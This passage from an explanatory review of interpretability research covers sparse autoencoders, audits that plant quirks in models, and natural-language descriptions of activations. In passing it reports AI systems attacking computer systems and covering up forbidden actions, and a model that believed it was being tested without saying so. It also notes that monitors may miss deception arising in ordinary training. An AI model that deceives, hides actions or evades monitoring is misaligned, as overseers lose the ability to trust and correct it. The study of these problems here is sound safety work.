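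Other choices had less predictable effects. Mixing in unrelated data lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of the training methods changed between quirks and between model families. Repeating the training with the data in a different order had little effect, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain these differences. But the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk, which was hard to detect anyway.

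The study used small models and simple quirks, so the exact accuracies may not apply to larger models. It still shows that testing a method on a language model with a known answer doesn't solve the problem of transfer, because the way researchers plant a behavior can affect how easy it is to find. In terms of the Bayesian example, a quirk that is artificially easy to find raises the chance that a method will pass the test even if it can't find natural problems.

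The best results also generally required a comparison with the original model, but when a problem develops during ordinary training, there may be no clean version to compare with. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing methods on a set of models that covers several quirks and training methods, including copies, and reporting how often each quirk appears.

These results are also relevant to newer methods that describe activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one language model to turn an activation into a written description and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Both models are trained to make the reconstruction more accurate, much like an SAE, but with text in place of feature strengths.

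In a test on a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with these descriptions did better than agents with other tools, in some cases without seeing the model's training data. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also pointed to cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with independent methods. These checks matter because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Repeating the misaligned-model test on models trained in several ways would show how much the agents' success depends on how researchers planted the behavior.

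### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts than to acting on known ones. They cite an evaluation with 500 known concepts, in which several simpler methods, including asking a language model directly, detected the concepts better than SAEs did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept. Peng and colleagues see more promise for SAEs in tasks where the goal is to find the concept, such as finding which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it.

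They call a concept "unknown" if its relevance isn't known in advance, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may be familiar with surprise but not know that surprising headlines get more clicks. Tests on familiar concepts such as chess pieces are therefore still relevant to discovery, although using the labels to pick the best feature overstates how well a method would do at discovery.

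The distinction explains many of the disappointing results, but it covers two kinds of discovery that need different evidence. Researchers might use an SAE to form the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks. They can test this on new headlines, and it can be useful even if the language model never uses surprise for anything. They might also use an SAE to form the hypothesis that a model plans a rhyme before writing a line of poetry. This is a claim about the model itself, so they need to change the feature and see whether the rhyme changes.

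Discovery can also be useful without being complete. The viral feature in Nucleotide Transformer led researchers to contaminated data, regardless of how many other concepts the SAE had missed. For safety, however, researchers often want to know that something is absent from a model, such as an intention to deceive. The lack of an SAE feature for it doesn't establish that. Even the best chess SAEs lacked accurate features for many piece positions that a linear probe could detect, and synthetic tests suggest that rare concepts are the most likely to be missing.

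A sensible approach is to use SAEs to suggest concepts, then train probes and run interventions on the important ones. Peng and colleagues don't rule out using SAEs for known concepts, and they cite newer methods that have narrowed the gap with simpler methods.

### Where practice stands

Leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. It had already made SAE research a lower priority after negative results.

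Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of studying how models think and generalize.

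One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such incidents, researchers often need to know what was happening inside the model when it acted.

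Monitoring a language model or investigating its actions doesn't require a complete list of its concepts, so low coverage in chess isn't a decisive objection to using interpretability methods for either purpose. But a monitor has to work on rare cases, and an investigator has to know whether an apparent thought influenced the model's action. A monitor could detect planted deception reliably and still miss deception that developed during ordinary training. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing monitors on behaviors planted in several ways, and by measuring false alarms on similar but harmless cases.

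### What each kind of evidence supports

No evidence of this kind tells us what share of a language model's concepts an SAE finds. The strongest claims it does support are narrower:

| Evidence | Strongest claim about language models |
|---|---|
| An SAE recovers synthetic concepts | The method can work if the model's concepts resemble the synthetic ones. |
| The SAE's loss favors wrong features on synthetic data | The same fault is likely wherever a language model's activations have the structure that causes it. |
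| An SAE misses a variable that probes can read and edits can change in a game model | A missing feature doesn't show that a language model lacks the concept. |
| A protein or genome feature leads to a new fact that researchers confirm | SAEs can suggest true facts that researchers didn't put on their list. |
| An SAE matches a labeled dictionary on one language task | The SAE captures the listed attributes well enough to control them on that task, in that model. |
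| A method finds a planted behavior in models trained in several ways | The method can find that behavior without relying on the traces of a single training method. |
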